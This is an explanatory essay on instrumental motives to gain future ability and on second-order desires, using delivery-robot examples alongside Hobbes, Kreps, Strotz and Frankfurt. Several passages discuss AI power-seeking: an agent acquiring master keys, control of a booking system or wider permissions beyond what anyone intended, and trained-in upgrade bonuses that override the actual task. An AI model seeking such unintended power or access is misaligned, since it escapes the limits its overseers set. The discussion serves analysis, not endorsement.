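# Second-Order Desires and the Motive to Gain Future Ability in Artificial Agents

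## The question and the concepts behind it

An agent can often reach a goal better by first becoming more able, whether by learning something, gathering resources or gaining control over its surroundings. For example, a student learns Portuguese before moving to Lisbon, and a firm saves for years before it builds a second factory. Philosophers have studied the motive behind such behaviour as part of the theory of desire, and computer scientists have built versions of it into programs. A practical question for artificial agents is whether a machine should have this motive at all, and in what form. A motive that leads a machine to learn something useful could also lead it to seek money, access or control that nobody meant it to have.

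A small example shows most of the problem. A delivery robot makes one delivery an hour. It can stop work for two hours to install an upgrade that doubles its rate to two an hour. On a ten-hour shift, the upgrade leaves eight working hours, so the robot makes 16 deliveries instead of 10. On a three-hour shift, it leaves one working hour, so the robot makes 2 deliveries instead of 3. A shift of T hours yields 2(T − 2) deliveries with the upgrade and T without it, and the two are equal at four hours. The robot's goal includes nothing about upgrades, but the robot has a reason to install one if enough time remains to more than make up for the lost deliveries.

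Whether the installation is worthwhile also depends on its chance of success. If it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt uses up two hours without making the robot faster, the expected number of deliveries on the ten-hour shift is 16p + 8(1 − p). This is more than the 10 deliveries the robot would make without the installation whenever p is above one quarter.

"Should" could mean here that the motive serves the agent's goal or that people have good reason to build an agent that has it, and either can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) draws a similar distinction between what would cohere with an agent's other attitudes and what the agent has reason to do. Its example is a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. Pressing it would fit his aims, but that doesn't mean he has reason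 to press it. Likewise, an upgrade might help a robot make more deliveries and still be something its owner would forbid, for example because the parts come out of another robot.

### Goals, desires and ability

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Making deliveries is the robot's final goal, and getting the upgrade is an instrumental one. An agent can want the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which uses "intrinsic" for what an agent wants for its own sake, gives the example of a father who may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. An agent could likewise want to be more able as both a final and an instrumental goal.

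The reason to pursue an instrumental goal comes from the end it serves, but serving an end isn't always enough to justify a means. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska, but the flight there costs more than the job pays. They shouldn't fly, even though flying would get them to the job. The upgrade on a three-hour shift fails in the same way. A means can also be superfluous. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain, and a second drug would first neutralise it, then combine with it into a compound that relieves the same pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality points out that the doctor seems to have no reason to give the second drug, however cheap it becomes. An upgrade that adds speed a robot can't use is also superfluous.

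The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known in this area for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he also wrote that there is no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of intelligence that are useless to it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

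Whether a robot has desires depends on what a desire is. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The simplest version of this theory is too broad, since it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The usual fix is to require a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring the thing about. A robot that drifts left because of a bent wheel has no desire to go left, since nothing in it selects actions because they lead left. Suppose another robot chooses its route, and changes it when a road is closed, because its model of the city predicts an earlier arrival. That robot does satisfy the revised definition, at least if its model counts as belief. Other philosophers hold that desire consists in dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, and on that view the robot may have no desires.

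*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, cautiously treats words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying human-like intention or consciousness. Little of what follows depends on whether that view is right, because we can ask what a machine will do either way.

Desires can also be about other desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous with his 1971 theory of the will. Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt define a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. In wider use, a second-order desire is any desire about one's own desires, including the desire to be rid of one. Someone who wants to want to exercise has a second-order desire. If they want the desire to exercise to be the one they act on,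 they have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

Second-order desires are distinct from the motive to gain ability, but the two can overlap, because changing one desire can make an agent better able to satisfy others. The robot's desire for an upgrade is first-order, since its object is a piece of hardware. Suppose instead that the robot has somehow acquired a preference for quiet streets, that the detours mean it makes one fewer delivery a day, and that it is disposed to get rid of the preference for that reason. It now has a desire about one of its own desires, as a means to making more deliveries. Many human second-order desires look similar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a man wants not to act on his urge to yell at a drunken reveller, mostly because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window.

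Future ability is how well an agent will be able to reach its goals at a later time, including goals it doesn't have yet. If the depot reassigns the robot to collecting litter tomorrow, a good map of the city will still be useful, but faster parcel handling will not. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The parcel upgrade adds very little power. A master key to every building in town would add a lot, as would authority over the booking system for the charging stations, since a robot could use either for deliveries, litter collection, surveillance or extortion. Power-seeking means choosing actions that lead to more power, whether the agent wants that power as a means or as an end.

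### Learning from reward and acting on instructions

Much of the theory on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. For the robot, the state is the hours left and whether it has the upgrade, the actions are delivering and installing, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel delivered. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy.

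A state's value can differ from the reward for reaching it. Installing the upgrade earns no reward, but if the agent simply delivers from then on, the state "upgraded, eight hours left" has a value of 16, while "not upgraded, eight hours left" has a value of 8. An agent that chooses by value will therefore seek the upgrade on a long shift, even without being told that upgrades are good.

Many systems also discount, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives an hour later counts γ times as much. If the robot's shift never ends, its discounted total without the upgrade is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). With the upgrade, it makes no deliveries for two hours and then two an hour forever, for a total of 2γ²/(1 − γ). The upgrade gives the higher total only if 2γ² is greater than 1, which means γ must be above roughly 0.71. At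 γ = 0.9, the total is 16.2 with the upgrade and 10 without. At γ = 0.5, it is 1 with the upgrade and 2 without, so the robot never upgrades, even though its shift never ends. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligent agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped.

The agents now in wide use are less tidy than this. A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The 2026 survey *AI Agent Systems* describes a typical agent as a model inside a loop that observes an environment, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and checks the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often set the goal in ordinary language. The tools may include a web browser or control of a computer. Staufer and colleagues included an agent in their index only if, among other requirements, it could take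 a high-level objective such as "make money", break it into subgoals, and make at least three tool calls on its own.

Such an agent has its own equivalents of the robot's upgrade. It can write a script that speeds up the rest of the job, save notes for later sessions, or ask for wider permissions. But it usually has no reward signal to consult while it works. Developers may have used rewards to train the model, but when a user gives it a task, it works from a text instruction and whatever dispositions the training produced. Nobody can read its final goals off a formula, as one can with the robot.

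### Four origins of the motive

An agent's motive to seek more ability could have at least four sources: the agent may work out anew for each task that it needs more ability, its designers may have built the motive in as a final goal, it may have acquired the motive in training, or it may endorse the motive on reflection. These can be very hard to tell apart while extra ability is useful to the agent.

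The following example separates them. The robot can repeat the upgrade as often as it likes, and each upgrade takes two hours and doubles its speed again. With an endless supply of parcels, the best plan for a ten-hour shift is three upgrades, which leave four hours at eight deliveries an hour, 32 in all. A fourth makes no difference, since two hours at sixteen also gives 32. If the depot then changes its procedures and hands over at most two parcels an hour, one upgrade is still worth having, but any more are superfluous, and the best possible total drops to 16.

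A robot that works out what it needs for each task installs one upgrade and delivers 16 parcels. It has no standing interest in speed. Philosophers find little mystery in human desires of this sort. A rational person who wants one thing and comes to believe that another would help to get it will want the other too, about as strongly as it seems useful, and will stop wanting it when it no longer seems useful. The robot does have to know about the new limit. If its model of the depot is out of date, the same reasoning leads it to install three upgrades, and it delivers 8 parcels by the end of the shift, fewer than if it had never upgraded.

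Designers might instead build the motive in, for instance by adding a bonus of 5 to the robot's reward for every upgrade it completes. With endless parcels, the bonus has little visible effect, as the robot installs four upgrades and still delivers 32 parcels. Under the new limit, two hours of delivering earn it 4 points and two hours of upgrading earn 5, so it upgrades all day and delivers nothing. With a bonus of 3, it would have stopped after one upgrade, like the robot that calculates. Whether a built-in motive does harm can therefore depend on the size of the bonus, even if that size made no visible difference when the designers chose it. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, a paper from 2024, uses the word "needs" for desires that a designer writes into a robot, such as keeping its battery charged. It uses "missions" for desires that a robot acquires during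 its working life, including those it generates for itself as means to its needs. In people, the closest equivalent to a need is an innate desire, perhaps for food or a gentle touch.

The motive can also be left over from training. Suppose the robot was trained on long shifts with endless parcels, where three upgrades at the start always led to the highest reward. Training strengthened whatever produced that behaviour, which could have been calculation, a fixed routine, or valuing speed for its own sake. Under the depot's limit, a robot with the routine and a robot that values speed would both make three upgrades and 8 deliveries, unless further learning corrected them. Moving the upgrade station would help to tell them apart, because the first robot would drive to the empty spot and the second would look for the station. A theory by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers a human parallel.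 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire illustrates it with a young child whose mother's presence regularly comes before a full stomach and a dry bottom. Through reward-based learning, the child comes to want her presence for its own sake.

Endorsement on reflection requires more of the agent than the other origins do, because the agent must represent and assess its own motives. Michael Smith, another philosopher, has proposed that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce an intrinsic desire for it. This is hard to check by introspection, since the new desire might only be an instance of an older desire to be rational. Whether the robot endorses its interest in upgrades depends on the standard it applies. If it judges that interest by deliveries, it will approve of it while parcels are plentiful and reject it once the depot sets its limit.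 But Bostrom allows that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. A robot whose goal was to be the type that always improves itself would still approve of upgrades that added no deliveries. Even a robot that rejects its interest in upgrades may spend the shift at the upgrade station if it can't alter the part of itself that produces the interest.

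## Wanting the means to future desires: Hobbes to the economics of flexibility

The robot's upgrade served a goal the robot already had. People also gather means before they know what they will use them for, as when someone saves money with nothing particular in mind. Thomas Hobbes gave an early explanation of this in *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". This definition covers any means to any good, so even the parcel upgrade would count, though its use is narrow. Hobbes's examples of power include strength, prudence and eloquence, as well as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more power.

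Hobbes thought happiness was a continual movement from one desire to the next. People want to enjoy what they desire today and also to secure the means to whatever they will desire later. He concluded that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Even someone content with moderate power may seek more, because they can't be sure of keeping what they have without gaining more. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

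This argument depends heavily on the presence of rivals. Hobbes thought that people who compete for riches or command get what they want by killing, subduing or driving off their rivals, which makes any fixed amount of power unsafe. Where a strong government offers protection, he expected the fear of death, the love of ease and even the desire for knowledge to dispose people to obey it. So the wish for security can lead people either to seek power or to live under someone else's. Some kinds of power also bring danger, and Hobbes warned that riches without generosity expose their owner to envy.

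In this argument power is always a means, although John Stuart Mill later observed that people can come to want money and power for their own sake.

### Reasons from desires one doesn't have yet

Hobbes assumed that people care about their future desires. Suppose a man doesn't. He is going to Italy next year and will want to speak Italian there, but he has no interest in the language now. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that such a man still has a reason to start learning, because reasons are timeless. According to Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, this view implies that the trip is a reason to learn the language now, to enrol in a beginners' course, and to speak fluently on arrival. Nagel accepted that nobody acts without some desire, but he thought that recognizing the reason could produce the desire.

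The opposing view, usually traced to David Hume, is that only present desires give reasons. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) sets out three consequences of this view that Nagel thought absurd. A person may have no reason to prepare for something he knows he will want. He may have a reason to prepare for something he will later have reason not to do. He may even have a reason to do now what he expects to have reason to undo. In Nagel's view, someone who reasons like this treats his future self as less real than his present one.

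MacIntosh replies that demanding more prudence than present desires support would disrespect the reasons the person has now. Most people now want their future to go well, and the Humean can explain ordinary prudence by that desire. Nagel tried to counter this explanation with the example of someone who has a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Acting on that desire seems irrational, but a Humean can't just dismiss present desires with future objects, since the account of prudence relies on them. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* argues that the view can handle both cases.

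In *Rationality and Time*, Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) attacked the popular view that rational people pursue their own long-term interest. This view treats differences between people as supremely important and differences between times in one life as unimportant. If someone can ask why they should care about other people's aims, they can also ask why they should care about aims they don't have yet. One response is the present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do what serves their present aims, so a future desire matters only if the person cares about it now. Rabinowicz (2016) reads Parfit as choosing the other response, which is to be impartial both between people and between times. But *Reasons and Persons* recommends a "critical" present-aim theory, on which some desires can be irrational and others, possibly including concern for one's own future, can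 be rationally required.

These views differ on whether an agent has reason to gather means only when its present concern for the future does not extend far enough. If tonight is the delivery robot's last shift before it moves to litter collection, and it aims only to deliver parcels, protecting its map of the city serves no present aim. On Nagel's view, the later job would be a reason to protect the map, if a robot can have reasons at all. The standard reinforcement learning agent fits the present-aim pattern because its value function scores every future state by a single reward.

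In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls defined primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own aims in life. They could still reason that more primary goods would probably help them achieve those aims. He conceded that some of them might turn out not to want more, perhaps for religious reasons, but nobody would have to accept the extra. Amartya Sen later objected that equal incomes don't give people equal abilities, since someone who can't walk may need more money to get around.

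### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists had been trying to put similar reasoning into mathematics since the early 1960s. At a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Tjalling Koopmans described a decision maker who gives up some immediate satisfaction to keep "more doors" open later. A planner, for instance, might choose machinery that can make many kinds of product, even though more specialized machinery would be cheaper if the planner knew what the economy would need. Koopmans had made a first attempt to formalize the idea, published in 1964 as *On Flexibility of Future Preferences*, but admitted that it hadn't gone very far.

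Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, where a menu is a set of items from which the person will later pick one. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they find every menu at least as good as any smaller menu made from its items. Such a person may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who knows which item they will pick from the combined menu has no such strict preference, because one of the two menus already contains that item.

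Kreps showed that, given one further condition on how menus combine, a person with this preference chooses as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where the sum runs over the possible tastes s, p(s) is the probability of each, and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. For each taste, take the best item on the menu, multiply its value by the probability of the taste, and add up the results.

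Say someone is packing for a weekend away and is equally likely to want to read or to swim. A novel is worth 10 to them if they want to read and 0 if they want to swim, and a swimsuit has the reverse values. Packing both is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. Packing only one is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 5, so if the second item added 6 in luggage fees, they should leave it behind.

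The second item adds at most 5 in this example. If the chance of wanting to read is p, it adds 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 1 when p is 0.9 and nothing when p is 1. It also adds less if the items can partly substitute for each other. At even odds, if the wrong item were worth 8 instead of 0, packing one item would be worth 9 and the second would add only 1. The second item also adds nothing unless the person learns what they want before choosing. In the original example, if they must choose between the novel and the swimsuit in advance, having both is worth 5, the same as having one.

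An agent that is sure of its goals can still gain from flexibility if it is unsure about the world, because s can stand for a fact as well as a taste. Suppose one of a city's two bridges will close tomorrow, each equally likely, and a delivery robot can make ten deliveries if it gets across and none if it doesn't. A permit for one bridge is worth 5 expected deliveries, and permits for both are worth 10. But if the robot knows which bridge will stay open, the other permit is worthless. With only one possible s, the value of a menu is the value of its best item, so adding an inferior item makes no difference.

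That result applies only to spare options. An agent with no uncertainty may still want many means if it knows it will use them all. Someone who is sure they will read on Saturday and swim on Sunday should pack both a book and a swimsuit.

The tastes in Kreps's model are part of an "as if" description, and choices between menus don't fully reveal them. Suppose the traveller has a one in four chance of wanting to read, in which case the novel is worth 20, and a three in four chance of wanting to swim, in which case the swimsuit is worth 6⅔. Every menu would have the same value as before. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini identified the set of possible tastes by letting menus contain lotteries as well as plain items. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), Ahn and Sarver added the person's later choices to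 the data, so they could separate the probabilities of the tastes from their strengths. They also showed how to recognise someone who correctly anticipates their own choices, and someone who completely overlooks a taste that later turns up. Someone who overlooks a taste in this way will keep too few options open by their own later standards.

*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the model to repeated choice, where what someone picks today affects the menu they face tomorrow. For example, money saved this month adds to what one can buy next month. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since argued for a related bias in agents whose desires are unknown, towards choices that leave more choices for later.

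### When fewer options are better

Kreps's model assumes that an extra option never does harm. Twenty-four years earlier, Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had explained why a rational person might pay to have fewer options. He asked whether people who discount the future according to how far away it is would stick to their own best plans.

Often they won't. Someone might divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They can have £60 in ten days or £100 in thirteen. Today the first is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the second 100/14, or about 7.1, so they plan to wait. On the tenth day the £60 is worth 60 and the £100 only 25, so they take the £60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments in which people and other animals show reversals of this kind. Strotz proved that,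 in his model, only discounting at a constant rate, as with the robot's factor γ, always avoids them. With a factor of 0.9 a day, £100 is worth about 1.2 times as much as £60 three days earlier, however far off the two rewards are.

People who foresee the problem can plan around their later choices or remove some of them. Strotz's examples of removal include savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments even though he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to pay for options instead.

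Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a subtler cost. In the morning, someone would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but at noon they will crave the hamburger. Even if they resist, resisting is unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer give each item x a value u(x), which is what it is worth when there is nothing else on the menu, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu is

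U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y both range over the menu. At lunch the person picks the item with the highest u + v. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 and 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both dishes, the person still orders the vegetarian one, but the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If v for the hamburger were 8, they would order it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

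The two motives can conflict in a single decision. Suppose the temptation value is again 3 and the kitchen runs out of the vegetarian dish with probability q. If it runs out, a diner at a purely vegetarian restaurant gets nothing, which is worth 0. That restaurant is therefore worth 10(1 − q), while one that also serves hamburgers is worth 7(1 − q) + 4q. The diner does better at the purely vegetarian restaurant only if q is below 3/7, or about 43%.

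Gul and Pesendorfer assumed that two menus combined are no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. They noted that this fails if temptations add up. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), argued that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and proposed weaker conditions. In both versions, extra options can make an agent worse off because of a conflict inside the agent. A machine that discounts at a constant rate and loses nothing by resisting an option has no reason of this kind to give options up.

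Such a machine could still have a reason to give up options because of how others would respond. Thomas Schelling made this point famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, two delivery robots might meet in a narrow lane. If one reverses, it loses ten minutes, and if neither does, both lose an hour. A robot benefits from having no reverse gear if the other robot can detect this, because the other then loses less time by reversing than by waiting. If neither robot has a reverse gear, both lose the hour.

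### Choosing for a self with different values

Shefrin (2025) says that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people seem to change their minds over time, as procrastinators do. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers deeper changes in what someone values. His character Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Kreps's formula would count the freedom to decide later in favour of waiting, because it counts the satisfaction of every possible future taste as a benefit. But Fernando would do better to sign, judged by his present values.

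Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. The choice can then depend on the weights. Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the inheritance at 4, but after retirement will value them at 2 and 9. If his retired self gets weight w and his present self gets 1 − w, the donation scores 10 − 8w and the inheritance 4 + 5w, so he should sign if w is below 6/13, or about 0.46. This assumes that we can compare the strength of values across selves, a difficulty Pettigrew discusses in a full chapter.

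A change in someone's desires can't be judged well by the old desires alone or by the new ones alone. *The Desire Machine* points out that losing a desire usually makes its object less likely to come about, since the person stops working towards it. Nearly every change is therefore a mistake by the standard of the old desires, including the changes that come with growing up. The best change by the standard of the new desires would be to want whatever happens anyway. The paper describes an imaginary machine that does this to its users, who lose all motivation to act and have no use for power because they already want whatever happens. Its remedy is to count a satisfied desire for more the more its object is worth wanting, which means giving up the idea that a person's desires alone settle what is good for them.

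MacIntosh accepts the first standard but thinks it allows more change in values. In his view, a rational agent should keep its current values unless replacing them would serve those values better. If a value affects only the agent's own actions, the agent does better to keep it. Replacing it can be better when other people respond to what the agent wants. For example, a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence may get help from others only if he comes to care about keeping agreements, so his present aim gives him a reason to acquire a different one.

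Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, has no such outside incentive. He values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with his friends is a waste of time, yet he would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would lead him to do so.

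## Desires about desires: Frankfurt's account of 1971 and its critics

Giang's wish to value frivolity more is a desire about his own values. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of persons on such desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals have desires and make choices, and Frankfurt thought some might even deliberate, but in his view only persons care which of their desires they act on. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will* alongside his own reply.

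### The therapist and the three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. Suppose someone wants to go to bed and also wants to finish a film. If they keep watching, the desire to finish the film is their will, even if they had firmly intended to go to bed. To have a second-order volition is to want a certain desire to be one's will. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will.

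Frankfurt's example is a therapist who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what they felt. He therefore wants to crave the drug, and to feel a real inclination to take it. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he has no wish to act on the craving, and he might even arrange things so that he couldn't.

The essay's best-known examples are three addicts with the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can sensibly say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

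Frankfurt defines free will as the freedom to have the will one wants, so none of his three addicts has it. The unwilling addict has a will he doesn't want, and the wanton has no view about what his will should be. The willing addict has the will he wants, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says this is only a coincidence, since he would take the drug whatever he preferred. Frankfurt still thinks the willing addict acts freely and may be morally responsible, because he has made the desire his own.

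A second-order volition need not include a wish to be rid of the desire it opposes. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan, a former smoker, would have been content to keep wanting cigarettes if that had made it no harder to stop smoking. Greenspan also describes a cat, Rambo, who sometimes comes when called, sometimes only moves his tail, and sometimes does not respond. He may have reasons, such as wanting to avoid having his claws clipped, but he presumably has no view about which of them he would like to act on, so he is a wanton too.

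Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults. An objection in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that we would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. Frankfurt admits that his usage is somewhat arbitrary for creatures that have second-order desires but no second-order volitions. His distinction between caring and not caring about one's will doesn't depend on who counts as a person.

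### Ranking one's own preferences

Richard Jeffrey brought a similar idea into decision theory in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), which Watson lists among several articles that drew such distinctions at about the same time. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so the agent can rank it too. Jeffrey's example is a smoker who prefers smoking but would rather be someone who prefers abstaining. He can hold both preferences without contradiction. A cigarette tonight may appeal to him more than an evening without one, but being someone who prefers abstaining may appeal to him even more, because years of better health would probably follow.

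In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen discussed ranking complete orderings of options, not just single preferences. Three options can be ordered in six ways, not counting ties, and a "meta-ranking" ranks those six orderings. Sen was objecting to economists who used one ordering to represent a person's welfare, interests and actual choices. Someone's choices may follow one ordering and their welfare another, and a meta-ranking can express which ordering they would like to act on.

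Sen applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. If both acted as though they had more cooperative preferences, both would do better by their actual preferences. So even a selfish person can have a reason to rate someone else's preference ranking above their own.

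In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. This explains how an addict can crave a drug without valuing it. But the definition has difficulty with Frankfurt's therapist, who desires to desire the drug but surely doesn't value it. The obvious repair is to exclude cases in which someone wants the desire only as a means to something else, as the therapist wants the craving in order to treat his patients. The repaired definition would also exclude the robot that wanted to lose its preference for quiet streets, since it wanted this only because quiet streets meant fewer deliveries.

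### What gives a higher-order desire its authority

The unwilling addict's second-order volition is supposed to show which of his conflicting desires he really sides with. Watson questioned this in *Free Agency* (1975), because a second-order volition is itself a desire and only adds another competitor to the conflict. The addict might not care whether it wins, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires. If a third-order desire is needed to rule that out, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

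Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work need not ask whether he wants to want this. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary, because Frankfurt merely refuses to go any higher, or an admission that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire a person's own. He also argued that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. They first ask what is worth doing, and only afterwards, if at all, want the matching desire to prevail.

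Watson's own account separates valuing from desiring. He imagines a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She desires this for a moment but sees no merit in it, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. On this account, an action is unfree when what moves a person differs from what they judge best. A person's values have authority because they can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. If they set aside all of their values, they would have no point of view from which to choose.

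Neither account deals easily with indoctrination. In his introduction to the 1982 volume, Watson remarked that the citizens of *Brave New World* might well act on exactly the desires they want to act on, and he conceded that the problem applied equally to his own essay. Presumably conditioning can produce values as well as desires. Frankfurt was not much troubled by this. He wrote that if someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. In his 2004 lectures, published as Frankfurt (2005), *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, he maintained that people become responsible for their characters by accepting them, however they came to have them.

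Eleonore Stump's *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) makes Frankfurt's condition stricter by giving the intellect a role. On her account, someone has a second-order volition only if they have concluded by their own reasoning that the lower-order volition is good to pursue, though the reasoning may be hasty, unconscious or invalid. She argued that this revised account survives both the regress and the objection from manipulation.

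Frankfurt tried at least two further ways of stopping the regress, which Peeters (2016) describes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. One compares evaluating a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check the result forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect the next check to differ. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating a desire when they find no conflict and expect none. This explains why stopping can be reasonable, but it explains authority less well, because the checks on a sum are evidence for a correct answer and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a desire.

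Frankfurt later answered, in 1992, that a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no tendency to change their condition. This stops the regress, since the absence of a tendency is not another desire that needs approval. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a condition and fits badly with Frankfurt's picture of persons as active. David Velleman, whom Peeters discusses, compared Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict, disowning a desire, with the illness of one of Freud's patients, who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's reading, the patient became ill because he disowned the hatred, and would have been better off living with mixed feelings.

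Frankfurt later called the absence of such conflict wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person acts on the desire they want to act on, and no higher-order desire opposes it. Frankfurt also came to think that a desire someone disowns gives them no reason to act. If a father who loves his son has a sudden urge to shoot him, the urge gives him no reason at all to fire. Frankfurt and Watson nearly agree about such cases, but they disagree about whether the will or a judgement of value settles them.

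Watson was right that a desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. The distinction between orders is still useful for describing what an agent wants, which is enough to classify the wish for ability.

### Is the wish for more ability second-order?

A desire to gain some future ability is usually not a second-order desire. We can tell by asking what would have to be true for the desire to be satisfied. A delivery robot's desire for a hardware upgrade is satisfied once the hardware is in place, whatever the robot desires. The same holds if the means is very general, such as a master key, or if the goal is years away. These are first-order desires for means to a goal the agent already has.

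An agent could instead want to get whatever it comes to want, which is close to the attitude Hobbes ascribed to everyone. This desire is second-order in the wide sense of being about the agent's desires, since they determine what would satisfy it. It isn't second-order in Frankfurt's sense, because the agent doesn't want to have any particular desire or to be moved by one. An agent without this desire can still prefer to keep its options open because it is uncertain about the world.

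Suppose the robot that moves to litter collection tomorrow can save its map tonight by giving up one parcel, and that the map would let it collect six more bags. If it wants to get whatever it comes to want, it will save the map, provided that six bags tomorrow count for more than one parcel tonight. But if it can also choose how much litter it will want to collect, it can set the figure at one bag and get everything it wants without the map. The imaginary machine in *The Desire Machine* satisfies its users in much the same way. So an agent with this attitude has a reason to become more able only as long as it can't lower its future desires or would have to give up more to do so.

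A debate about moral motivation helps to show what is missing. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a good person's motives reliably follow their moral judgements. A good person who becomes convinced that they ought to vote for a different party, for example, normally comes to want to do so. One explanation is that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that their other moral desires derive from it. Smith called this kind of motivation a fetish, because good people care directly about honesty and the welfare of their children and friends, whereas someone motivated this way would care about such things only because they count as right.

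James Dreier answered the charge in *Dispositions and Fetishes* (2000) on behalf of philosophers who think that moral judgements don't motivate by themselves. He suggested that the good person might have a second-order desire to desire whatever is right. When they judge that they should keep a promise, this second-order desire leads them to form a new desire to keep it for its own sake.

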